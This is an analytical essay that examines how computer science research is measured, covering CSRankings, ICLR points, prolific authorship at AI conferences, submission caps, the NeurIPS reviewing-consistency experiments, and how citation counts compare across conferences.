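The FAQ says that the ranking is hard to game because the conferences are hard to get into, and that faculty already aim to publish there. That is a good answer to the worry that departments might invent output, but researchers can still choose where to send their work, and departments can choose whom to hire. Guzdial heard colleagues use the site twice in one day, once to praise a candidate for publishing at the listed conferences and once to argue that a hire would improve the department's position. *The Structure and Interpretation of Computer Science Academic Metrics* (Bowman, 2025) says that some researchers choose conferences for the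 ranking even when another would suit the work better. These anecdotes show that the ranking influences some decisions, but they don't show how many.

### ICLR Points

CSRankings does not attempt to estimate how much work a paper takes. Someone hiring a professor may have to compare a machine learning researcher who has ten papers with a programming languages researcher who has three. Zhongtang Luo of Purdue University devised ICLR points for such comparisons. One point is the average effort behind a paper at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS:

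effort per paper = professors in an area / papers at its leading conferences

ICLR points = effort per paper in the area / effort per paper in machine learning

Luo used CSRankings' areas, conferences and list of 30,402 professors at 646 universities, and took the papers for 2019 to 2023 from DBLP. Professors count equally towards each area they published in, so someone with papers in two areas adds half a professor to each.

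Programming languages had 278.34 professors and 736 papers, or 0.378 professors per paper. Machine learning had 1,716.55 professors and 22,851 papers, or 0.075 per paper. Dividing the two gives 5.03 points for a programming languages paper. These are ten of the 27 results:

| Area | Professors | Papers | ICLR points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | 101 | 252 | 5.34 |
| Programming languages | 278 | 736 | 5.03 |
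| Operating systems | 110 | 340 | 4.31 |
| Computer security | 656 | 2,769 | 3.15 |
| Algorithms and complexity | 483 | 2,121 | 3.03 |
| Artificial intelligence (AAAI, IJCAI) | 1,655 | 11,662 | 1.89 |
| Natural language processing | 767 | 9,420 | 1.08 |
| Machine learning | 1,717 | 22,851 | 1.00 |
| Robotics | 758 | 11,708 | 0.86 |
| Computer vision | 1,046 | 16,751 | 0.83 |

Luo also ranked universities by their total points after dividing each paper's points among its authors. For 1970–2024, Princeton was 17th, compared with 29th on CSRankings, and Northeastern was 28th, compared with 18th. Luo attributes such differences largely to adding up points instead of taking a geometric mean, because a sum helps specialised departments. The new positions are therefore weak evidence of whether the points are right. The ranking also applies point values from 2019–2023 to papers going back to 1970,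 when the effort behind a paper may have been quite different.

### Whether the points measure effort

Luo assumes that the average professor in every area puts in the same research effort each year. Even if professors work similar hours, some have more help than others. Suppose a machine learning professor has ten students and a programming languages professor has four. Their groups then have 11 and 5 people, including the professor. If effort is counted per person in the group, the programming languages paper falls from 5.03 points to 5.03 × 5/11, or about 2.3. Luo says student numbers and grants influence the result but has no data on them by area.

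Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, studied 398 group leaders in the life sciences in Britain and found that doubling a group's size less than doubled its output. If the same is true in computing, machine learning groups would need to be more than five times as large as programming languages groups for student numbers alone to explain a fivefold gap in papers.

Larger teams could also make AI papers appear to take less work than they do, because counting only professors leaves out everyone else who worked on them. Luo's data on 57 recent candidates for faculty jobs provide a rough check. AI candidates averaged 16.2 points before dividing credit among authors and 3.35 after, which implies about 4.8 authors per paper. For systems candidates, the figures were 21.9 and 4.08, or about 5.4 authors. So in this small sample, AI papers did not have more authors than systems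 papers, although author lists do not record how many hours each person worked.

The same candidates' totals give a reason to doubt that the points measure effort accurately. First-author papers earned AI candidates an average of 5.32 points each and systems candidates 9.66. If the two groups did similar amounts of work, their totals should have been similar. Luo suggests that departments have been especially keen to hire in AI, which could mean that they accept shorter records there. Or the points may exaggerate the effort behind systems papers.

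The formula also leaves out the cost of research. A machine learning paper may take less of a professor's time than a programming languages paper but cost far more in computing.

Luo's method also creates a bias by dividing each professor's effort equally among the areas they publish in. If someone writes nine machine learning papers and one programming languages paper, the single paper appears to take nine times as much work as each of the others. This may explain why papers at AAAI and IJCAI are worth 1.89 points. Those conferences cover all of AI, so they probably attract many professors who publish mainly elsewhere.

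Luo also counts every paper at each conference but only the professors on CSRankings' list, so papers written entirely by people outside the list make an area look easier. If such papers were 20% of the total in machine learning and 5% in programming languages, excluding them would reduce the programming languages figure from 5.03 to about 4.2.

The method could also understate the difference between areas. Luo's professor counts add up to about 12,700, so nearly 18,000 of the 30,402 people on the list do not count towards any area, presumably because they had no paper at these conferences during the five years. If more researchers try and fail to publish in programming languages than in machine learning, the method underestimates the effort behind a programming languages paper. Luo also assumes that most research effort goes into the listed conferences, but acknowledges that this is not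 true in bioinformatics or education, where journals matter more, so the 5.34 points for computational biology are unreliable.

The formula for the points includes neither author numbers nor rejection rates, although Bowman praises the points for taking account of both. Rejections affect the points only indirectly, because a professor's time includes work that never gets published. Bowman also expects the points to be hard to game, since a professor who moved to an area with more points per paper would have to do more work for each one. Luo, however, warns that professors might change areas to earn more points. Since the points are an average, a professor could also choose to write the easier papers within a high-scoring area.

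ICLR papers are not a uniform unit. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) found that acceptance rates at ICLR ranged from 18.3% to 46.0% by topic between 2021 and 2026. The conference also grew from 1,575 accepted papers in 2023 (Paper Copilot, *Venue Summary*) to 5,355 in 2026 (UBC Computer Science, 2026). If the number of machine learning papers doubled while the number of professors stayed the same, a programming languages paper would go from five points to ten for the same work.

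## Counting prolific authors at eleven AI conferences

Luo's points compare the average professor in one area with the average in another. Azad and Banu (2024), in *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, instead studied the most prolific authors. Using DBLP and conference websites, they collected 87,137 papers that 11 conferences published between 2014 and 2023. Five cover AI in general (NeurIPS, AAAI, ICML, ICLR and IJCAI), two cover vision (CVPR and ICCV), two cover language (ACL and EMNLP), one covers data mining (KDD) and one covers human-computer interaction (CHI).

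Azad and Banu call an author prolific if they publish at least five papers at one conference in one year. Someone with four papers each at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in the same year therefore doesn't qualify. Azad and Banu admit that five is arbitrary. They based it on IJCAI, where they say a limit of eight submissions per author had led to at most five accepted papers each.

By this definition, NeurIPS 2023 had more than 250 prolific authors out of over 13,000, or about 2%. Some authors have had over 20 papers at a single CVPR, and in 2023 one author had over 80 across the 11 conferences. At CVPR that year, about 1% of authors appeared on more than half the papers. Azad and Banu see this as a sign of inequity and suggest stricter authorship rules.

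The 1% figure looks too low. Azad and Banu also report over 250 prolific authors at "CVPR 2024", presumably meaning 2023, the last year in their data. If those people were 1% of CVPR's authors, the conference would have had more than 25,000 authors, nearly twice as many as NeurIPS. But CVPR is smaller than NeurIPS, so the true share was probably 2% or more.

### The figure most at risk from name errors

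In their methods section, Azad and Banu list the software they used for their analysis but do not describe how they matched names to people. The four-digit numbers that DBLP adds to shared names would have separated many namesakes if they kept them, but conference websites list names without such numbers.

Unlike the total of 87,137 papers, the count of 250 prolific authors at NeurIPS depends on author names. Two people with the same name and three papers each would be wrongly counted as one prolific author, but it would take many such errors to change the count much.

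The count of over 80 papers for one author is the figure most at risk of error, because a single record that combines papers by different people with the same name could produce it. Adding up 11 conferences increases the risk, because it can combine the papers of a vision researcher and a language researcher who share a name but may never publish at the same venue.

Merged records have reached the top of such a list before. *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* lists the ten authors with the most publications and marks some with an asterisk because they are disambiguation pages rather than people. The count of 80 may still be right, and it is the easiest of Azad and Banu's figures to check because it requires looking up only one name.

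### One per cent of authors on half the papers

Even with perfect name matching, the CVPR figure makes authorship sound more unequal than it is. Suppose a conference publishes 1,000 papers with five authors each, for a total of 5,000 author places. If 30 people have 15 papers each, they hold 450 places, or 9%. If the other authors average 1.5 papers each, there are about 3,000 of them, so the 30 are about 1% of all authors.

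The share of papers with at least one of the 30 depends on how often they work together:

| How the 30 collaborate | Papers with at least one of them | Share of papers | Share of author places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never with one another | 450 | 45% | 9% |
| Always in threes | 150 | 15% | 9% |
| Always in fives | 90 | 9% | 9% |

In the first row, 30 authors, or 1% of the total, appear on 45% of the papers. Every paper also has at least four authors from the other 99%, so that group appears on 100% of the papers. The two shares add up to 145%, so they don't measure how much of the work each group did.

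Azad and Banu wrongly compare their result with a report that the richest 1% of people captured nearly two thirds of new wealth. Whole counting credits every co-author with the full paper, so it counts the same paper several times, while each dollar of wealth is counted once. The comparable measure is fractional credit, and the 30 authors in every row have 9% of it.

Nine per cent is still nine times the prolific authors' share of the population. Prolific authors were on half of CVPR's papers, so they held at least 10% of the author places if each paper there also had five authors. The top 1% of Lotka's chemists had about 17% of the entries, though over ten years rather than one.

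Larger teams can also increase the share of papers with a prolific author, even if nothing else changes. If prolific authors fill 9% of author slots, distributed at random, then 38% of five-author papers and 48% of seven-author papers would include at least one of them. Part of the upward trend that Azad and Banu report at NeurIPS, CVPR and ICCV could therefore come from longer author lists.

### Why the highest count rises as a conference grows

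A larger conference will usually have a higher record, for the same reason that the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. Suppose that a third of a conference's authors have at least two papers, a third of those have at least three, and so on. Then

authors with at least k papers = A / 3^(k − 1)

where A is the number of authors. The highest count is likely to be near the k at which this formula gives one person.

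| Authors | Average papers each | Authors with five or more | Share with five or more | Likely highest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 729 | 1.5 | 9 | 1.2% | 7 |
| 6,561 | 1.5 | 81 | 1.2% | 9 |
| 59,049 | 1.5 | 729 | 1.2% | 11 |

Both the record for most papers by one author and the number of prolific authors rise in the larger conferences, even though nobody works any faster. The record would rise much faster under Lotka's inverse-square law, which predicts more authors with very high paper counts. It would grow almost in proportion to the number of authors, at least until it reached the most that one person could manage.

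A conference can also grow by publishing a larger share of the same people's work. A laboratory head who writes 20 papers a year might have four at NeurIPS when it is small and eight when it is twice the size. They would then count as prolific there without having written more papers.

Contaldi (2026) tried to adjust a similar count, for mathematics preprints on arXiv, for the growth in the number of papers. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the monthly number of papers rose from 3,945 to 8,203, and the number of authors with more than five papers rose from 3 to 53. Random samples of the 2026 papers, each the size of the 2025 set, averaged only eight such authors.

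This correction, which seems to attribute most of the rise to size, is too strong. Removing half the papers at random also removes about half of each person's output, so someone with eight papers drops to around four. The number of authors grew by 64%, which would have raised the number of prolific authors from three to about five if their share had stayed the same. The rest of the increase to 53 must come from higher output or from namesakes being counted as one person, which Contaldi notes happens more often in a larger sample.

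Contaldi's method would suit a conference that had doubled by accepting more papers from the same people. If a conference has grown by attracting new people, it is simpler to compare the share of authors with five or more papers. Azad and Banu also calculate that share, but they don't correct their highest individual counts for conference size.

### Papers per author and authors per paper

Since both papers per author and authors per paper have grown, it helps to look at them together:

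fractional output per author = papers per author / authors per paper

If four people each write one paper alone, they average one paper each under both whole and fractional counting. If they put all four names on all four papers, they average four under whole counting but still one under fractional counting. The fractional average is the number of papers divided by the number of distinct authors, so giving first authors a larger share of the credit does not change it.

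Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, applied this measure to 17 million journal articles in Semantic Scholar. The average computer science article had 2.6 authors in 2000 and 4.6 in 2024. Across the study's 23 fields, papers per author rose until 2020, but fractional output fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020, and by more than 20% in the last five years. The estimate of the recent fall is less reliable because many new papers are missing from Semantic Scholar. The study was also designed to cover only journals, so it omits most of the work that AI researchers consider important.

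Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, found the same pattern in preprints and conference submissions. (This is a separate study from the comparison of AI subfields by Li, Jin and colleagues.)

| Papers | Period | Papers per author | Authors per paper | Fractional output per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, all computer science | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | +53.1% | +80.0% | −14.9% |
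| arXiv, AI categories | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | +69.5% | +87.2% | −9.5% |
| ICLR submissions | 2017 to 2025 | +37.3% | +43.7% | −4.5% |
| DBLP, journals and conferences | 2010 to 2023 | +9.9% | +34.8% | −18.5% |

Submissions to ICLR grew 23.9-fold over those eight years, almost entirely because the number of people submitting grew 25-fold. The number of papers divided by the number of authors fell slightly, but the average author's name was on more papers because papers listed more authors on average.

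Established authors' output changed much more than this average did. Li and colleagues found 68,081 people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in both 2021 and 2025. Their average fractional output rose by 41%, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year. The overall average fell by 1%, with about 204,000 newcomers in 2025 averaging 0.33. These returning authors were also four years more senior by 2025, so some of their increase may be ordinary career progress.

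Li and colleagues object that counts like Azad and Banu's compare different people each year and so cannot show whether any individual is publishing faster. To find out, they ranked authors by output in 2018–2020 and followed the top 5%. Among those who published in both 2021 and 2025, fractional output rose for 56% and fell for 43%. Some people are publishing much more, but this is not true of leading authors in general.

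### Whose 4.5 papers a year?

A much higher average appears in Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue that the present system of large AI conferences is unsustainable. Their abstract reports that "per-author publication rates" have more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. They calculated this from CSRankings data:

papers per person = papers in the area / effective faculty

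Effective faculty are the professors active in an area, so the 4.5 papers are per professor rather than per author. Chen and colleagues adapted the faculty count from Luo, so the ratio is essentially the inverse of Luo's effort per paper.

Chen and colleagues count about 21,400 AI papers in 2024, and dividing by 4.5 gives about 4,750 professors. But NeurIPS alone had more than 25,000 authors the following year. As with Luo's points, the denominator leaves out students and company researchers. If one professor and nine students write five papers a year, this formula gives five papers per person when the true figure is half a paper.

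The ratio can also double without anyone working faster, if professors take on more students or companies publish more. Chen and colleagues use the ratio as evidence of growing pressure on researchers. It may be reasonable evidence of pressure on professors who supervise more projects each year, but it does not show that a typical student has to write twice as many papers as before.

### Large groups, collaboration, honorary authorship and divided papers

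One person can end up with dozens of papers in several ways. They may run a large group or collaborate on many projects. They may accept honorary authorship (also called gift authorship), which means being named on a paper without contributing enough to deserve it. Or they may split what would once have been one paper into several.

Take a professor with four students, each of whom writes one paper a year with the professor. This is how each change would appear in the records:

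| Change | Papers | Authors per paper | Papers per person | Fractional output per person | Professor's papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4 |
| The professor takes on four more students | 8 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 8 |
| Each student also helps with another student's paper | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Each student also joins another's author list without helping | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 4 |
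| The group divides each paper into two | 8 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 8 |

Real collaboration and honorary authorship produce identical records. Author lists alone therefore cannot settle how common honorary authorship is.

Cunningham and colleagues think that falling fractional output may be a sign that some people named on papers did little of the work. They argue that people with a fixed amount of time should be able to join more papers if they do less on each, so their total credit should stay the same. Larger teams lose time to things such as meetings, but better software should have reduced that loss. If total credit still falls, the cause could be names added for little work. On a four-author paper with one such name, the other three each get a quarter of the credit when they deserve a third.

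The decline that Cunningham and colleagues report is poor evidence that honorary authorship has grown, because newcomers with one paper also lower the average, whether or not they did their share. In the arXiv data, newcomers kept the average flat while established authors' fractional output rose by 41%. The decline is also steepest in the years when Cunningham and colleagues' data are least complete. Honorary authorship surely exists, and they cite a 1998 study that found it was already common in medical journals.

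The evidence for real collaboration is somewhat better. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019), in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, found that the number of authors at leading conferences grew 50% faster than the number of papers because people collaborated more. At eight of the ten conferences they studied, papers had significantly more authors than papers in the same subdiscipline generally. The success of large teams at these selective conferences suggests that the additional authors contribute, but doesn't prove it, because well-funded groups may have both larger teams and better papers. Research across disciplines doesn't fully explain the rise in author numbers either. Cunningham and colleagues found that author numbers had risen since 1990 at all five computing journals they looked at, some specialised and some interdisciplinary.

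Azad and Banu doubt that anyone can contribute substantially to 25 papers at one conference. The Association for Computing Machinery requires every author to make a significant intellectual contribution. Someone who spends 2,000 hours a year on only research has 80 hours per paper for 25 papers, or 25 hours per paper for 80 papers. Eighty hours is enough to shape a student's project, while 25 hours leaves time for regular advice and a careful reading of the draft. Some people would consider that advice and reading authorship, and others would put it in the acknowledgements.

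Large groups are probably the main reason for the longest publication lists, since a professor's total grows with every student who publishes. But group size cannot explain everything, because first-author papers have also become more concentrated, and supervisors are seldom first author. Li and colleagues found that among the 5% of people with the most first-author papers in 2018–2020, average first-author output rose by about a third between 2021 and 2025. The median stayed at two papers a year, while the 90th percentile rose by two thirds, so a minority are leading many more papers than before. They could be working faster, perhaps with AI tools, or dividing their work into smaller pieces.

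None of these studies measures division directly. An analyst could compare papers that the same authors published in the same year to see how much method, data and text the papers share. Statements of what each author did would be the best source for separating honorary authorship from collaboration. Cunningham and colleagues describe one standard scheme, CRediT, which has 14 roles. People who add honorary authors may also exaggerate those authors' contributions, but inventing a specific role is harder than adding a name.

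### Did the submission cap keep IJCAI stable?

IJCAI is the exception in Azad and Banu's data. Its numbers of papers and authors levelled off while other conferences grew, and prolific authors were on less than 3% of its recent papers. Azad and Banu attribute both results to IJCAI's limit of eight submissions per author, which they call a fair model.

The cap has not always been eight. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the limit for each year. The other figures here come from *Conference Information*, myhuiban's unofficial record of conference statistics.

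| IJCAI | Cap per author | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | none | 2,540 | 660 | 26.0% |
| 2018 | 10 | 3,470 | 709 | 20.4% |
| 2019 | 10 | 4,752 | 850 | 17.9% |
| 2020 | 6 | 4,717 | 592 | 12.6% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4,204 | 587 | 14.0% |
| 2022 | 8 | 4,535 | 679 | 15.0% |
| 2023 | 8 | 4,566 | 643 | 14.1% |
| 2024 | 8 | 5,651 | 791 | 14.0% |
| 2025 | 8 | 5,404 | 1,042 | 19.3% |

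Submissions rose by 37% in each of the first two years with a cap. They stopped rising in 2020, when IJCAI tightened the limit to six, which fits Azad and Banu's explanation. But they fell by 11% the next year, when IJCAI loosened the limit to eight, and rose by 24% in 2024, when the limit didn't change.

The number of papers IJCAI accepted depended more on its acceptance rate than on the number of submissions. Accepted papers fell by 30% in 2020, although submissions hardly changed. At the 2019 rate, IJCAI would have accepted about 844 papers instead of 592. In 2025, accepted papers rose by 32%, although submissions fell slightly. The apparent stability in Azad and Banu's data is therefore due in large part to how selective the organisers were, and it ended soon after the last year the data cover.

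A limit per author also does little to stop growth when the number of authors is rising. AAAI allowed each person ten submissions to its 2026 conference. According to AAAI (2026), it still received nearly 29,000 submissions from more than 75,000 people, and reviewed nearly twice as many papers as the year before. With five authors per paper, 75,000 people could submit 150,000 papers before they all reached the limit.

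The cap is a much better explanation for IJCAI's lack of prolific authors. If each submission has a 14% chance of acceptance, someone who submits eight has about a 0.2% chance of getting five accepted. Even if each has a 30% chance, that rises only to 6%. The threshold of five is therefore much harder to reach at IJCAI than at a conference without a cap. But the same people can send their other papers to NeurIPS or AAAI, so a balanced author list at IJCAI does not mean that output is more equal across the field.

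Caps can also harm the people Azad and Banu want to protect. Cao and colleagues describe a student whose only paper has a professor among its authors. If the professor goes over the limit and the conference rejects that paper without review, the student has no papers left, while the professor still has many. They prove that with three or more authors, it is sometimes impossible to remove only each person's excess papers. Suppose the limit is one, and Ana, Ben and Chloe have written three papers, one for each pair. If the conference keeps one paper, one of them has none, and if it keeps two, one of them is over the limit.

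In IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), the organisers report that growing submissions have put increasing strain on peer review. For 2026 they kept the limit of eight submissions per author and added a $100 fee per paper, which they waive if none of the paper's authors has another submission.

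## Comparing acceptance with later citations: the NeurIPS experiments

A ranking such as CSRankings, which counts papers at selective conferences, uses acceptance as a sign of quality. This is reasonable if a second set of reviewers would have chosen mostly the same papers, and if the papers that reviewers rated highest went on to influence other research. NeurIPS has tested the first condition twice by sending a sample of its submissions to two committees. Researchers have tested the second by comparing reviewers' scores with later citations.

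### Two committees for the same papers

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as NeurIPS programme chairs in 2014. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees that worked separately. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random, but assigned the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, by hand so that both committees had enough expertise. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted to accept it.

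Both committees finished reviewing 166 papers. One accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. Each committee therefore rejected about half of what the other accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. This time, neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew which papers had a duplicate. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, and each again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

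Two committees that accepted papers at random would also agree on many of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Their expected rate of disagreement is

chance disagreement = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of papers that the two committees accept. For 2021 this gives 35.1%, so the real committees did better than chance, but were closer to chance than to full agreement.

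The 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreements, while the 2014 figures leave withdrawn papers out. Removing them from the 2021 data makes the two experiments easier to compare:

| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021 without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 | 99 |
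| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 | 203 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% | 51% |

On this basis, the committees were about as consistent in 2021 as in 2014, but the 2014 experiment was too small to rule out a moderate change. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the papers the first one accepted.

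Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs in 2021 could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and the rate fell to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting those cases as disagreements. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight as talks or "spotlights", and only three papers were on both lists. An analyst who counts only highlighted papers to measure quality better would be using a noisier selection than all accepted papers.

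The experiment may also have created some disagreement. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the reviewers who had given higher scores, which could have hurt those papers' chances with the other committee.

### Luck in a researcher's count

Suppose two researchers each submit four papers, and every paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. There is a 73% chance that the two have different numbers of papers accepted, and a 29% chance that one has at least two more than the other. A university that submits 400 such papers can expect about 200 acceptances, typically give or take about ten. Randomness in acceptance decisions therefore affects comparisons between job candidates much more than comparisons between countries.

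Resubmission reduces the effect of bad luck in review. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared at other venues, including 72 at AAAI and 33 at ICML. A count that covers several conferences will include many of these papers.

Systematic differences do not average out in the same way. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* found that ICLR papers with the same score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. In the most extreme case, the gap was eightfold. A university that specialises in a topic with a low acceptance rate would be at a disadvantage however many papers it submitted.

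### Estimating disagreement from public reviews

Reviewing a tenth of submissions twice takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to estimate the same thing from ordinary reviews. Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + reviewer's usual generosity + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share.

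The true subjective share was probably higher. If reviewers had shared half the variation in scores and each committee had three independent reviewers, the correlation between the committees' average scores should have been 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75. It was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model because it is close to 0.50, but the model predicts 0.50 for two individual reviewers, not for two averages. The gap probably arose because reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and moved their scores closer together, which the model counted as agreement about quality.

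In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much reviewers agreed, then simulated two committees for each paper that had received a decision. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over time. But when Huang checked the method against NeurIPS 2021, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, below the actual 26.6%. The public ICLR scores date from after the discussion, so they too make reviewers look more consistent than they would be if they worked independently.

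Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, avoided this by using ICLR's first-round scores. They simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by average score, then repeated it with new reviewers. In 2023, 56% of the accepted papers would have been accepted again, but by 2027 only 47% would have. More than half of that fall came in 2027, when ICLR had a coarser rating scale and papers had fewer reviews.

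These simulations leave out anything reviewers and area chairs learn from the authors' replies. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in the reliability of final scores from 2018 to 2025. There is therefore good evidence that first-round scores have become less informative, but not that ICLR's final decisions have become more arbitrary.

### Reviewers' scores and later citations

Two committees could agree completely and still choose badly. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept whichever papers have the most references. To find out whether reviewers had chosen well, they looked up the 2014 papers in Semantic Scholar seven years later and measured

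citation impact = log₁₀(1 + number of citations)

On this scale, a paper with 9 citations scores 1, one with 99 scores 2 and one with 999 scores 3, so a few famous papers cannot dominate the result.

For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citation impact was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so it could easily be zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.04. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

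"Good" overstates a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in citation impact. However, Cortes and Lawrence could not find 584 of the rejected papers. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) similarly could not match 23% of ICLR submissions, mostly rejected papers that nobody had reposted on arXiv. If the missing NeurIPS papers had low scores and few readers, the true correlation for rejected papers was higher than 0.22.

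The result for accepted papers also understates what reviewers know, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. If the correlation across all submissions were 0.30, but scores varied only 40% as much among accepted papers, the correlation among accepted papers would be about 0.12.

Larger samples do show a small correlation. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with citations per month, also on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.15 for 4,920 accepted ICLR papers from 2018 to 2023, and between 0.09 and 0.10 in each year at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. The 2014 result is compatible with a correlation of this size, because 414 papers were too few to detect it.

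For ICML 2023, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, compared reviewers' judgements with the authors' own. They asked people with several submissions to rank them, then counted citations over the next 16 months. These are the average citations for each author's highest- and lowest-rated papers:

| Who rated the papers | Accepted: highest | Accepted: lowest | Rejected: highest | Rejected: lowest |
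|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Reviewers, after authors' replies | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. For accepted papers, this depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and reviewers scored below the authors' other work. If that paper counts for only one of the 280 authors compared, removing it reduces the citation gap based on authors' rankings to about 10 and changes the gap based on reviewers' scores to about 11. The authors' advantage is more convincing for rejected papers, where reviewers' scores had little relation to citations. That weak relation conflicts with the 2014 result, but Su and colleagues compared papers by the same person, while Cortes and Lawrence compared papers by different people.

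Accepted papers in the ICML data had about twice as many citations as rejected ones. This could mean that reviewers chose well, but acceptance also brings a paper more readers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, ICML had rejected seven.

Language models are not yet an easy replacement for reviewers' scores. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested five ways of using language models to rate ICLR 2025 submissions, and human scores tracked citations better than any of the five. The study used older, cheaper models, such as GPT-4o-mini, so current models might do better.

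### Means and medians at seven conferences

If acceptance is such a noisy measure, an analyst could count citations instead. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* covers 60,406 long papers from seven conferences between 2014 and 2024. The average number of citations per paper was 230 for ICLR, 163 for NAACL, 127 for NeurIPS, 98 for ACL, 81 for EMNLP, 56 for AAAI and 37 for IJCAI.

These averages say little about a typical paper. The study's main results use a slightly different version of the data, with 60,219 papers, and include medians:

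| Conference | Mean citations | Median citations | Papers with over 100 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 218 | 28 | 24% |
| ACL | 91 | 26 | 19% |
| EMNLP | 88 | 17 | 13% |
| AAAI | 57 | 15 | 10% |
| IJCAI | 38 | 12 | 7% |

ICLR's mean is nearly four times AAAI's, but its median is less than twice as high. ICLR's mean is more than double ACL's, while their medians are almost the same. The mean is useful for estimating a conference's total influence, since famous papers do have more influence. The median is a better guide to how often an ordinary accepted paper is cited.

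A single paper can noticeably raise a conference's average citation count. In 2019 NAACL published the paper that introduced BERT, a Google language model that became the starting point for much later work. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists 59,486 citations for BERT. Removing that paper from NAACL's 2,540 lowers the conference's average from 163 citations per paper to 140. The real drop is larger, because the count for BERT is older than the conference totals, which date from October 2025. The median would hardly change. ACL has the highest median of the three language conferences, even though NAACL has a much higher mean.

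The two versions of the data also differ on NAACL. The version with 60,219 papers has one more NAACL paper but 111,956 fewer citations, which lowers the average to 119. The study does not explain the difference. This version may have missed most of BERT's citations, if BERT had about 112,000 by late 2025. In that case, a single matching error could have moved NAACL from second place to third.

### Correcting citation counts

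Half of ICLR's papers in the larger dataset are from 2023 or 2024, compared with 22% of IJCAI's, so ICLR's have had less time on average to collect citations. ICLR's lead would probably be even greater among papers of the same age. Analysts can compare papers from the same year, divide citations by months since publication, or count citations over a fixed period, as Su and colleagues did. All three methods still favour work that is cited soon after publication; for example, a theoretical paper that becomes important after five years will look unimportant in a 16-month count.

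Citations also become more common as a field grows, because there are more new papers to cite the old ones. The usual correction divides a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 12 citations where the average is 4 scores 3, while one with 40 where the average is 20 scores 2. But famous papers distort these averages too. BERT adds at least 140 citations to the average for NAACL's 424 papers in 2019, so a paper from that year with 100 citations could seem below average. Ranking papers by percentile within their field and year avoids this, but someone still has to decide which papers belong to each field.

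*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* takes a different approach to growth, with a ratio called quality-quantity elasticity:

elasticity = (citations this year / citations last year) / (papers this year / papers last year)

The study counts the citations that all of a conference's papers in the dataset received in a given year. Elasticity fell at all seven conferences, which the study interprets as a sign that growth brings diminishing returns, but at least part of the decline is arithmetic. If a conference published 100 papers every year and each paper received 10 citations a year from then on, its yearly citations would be 1,000, then 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. Its elasticity would fall from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33, even though neither the size of the conference nor the quality of its papers changed.

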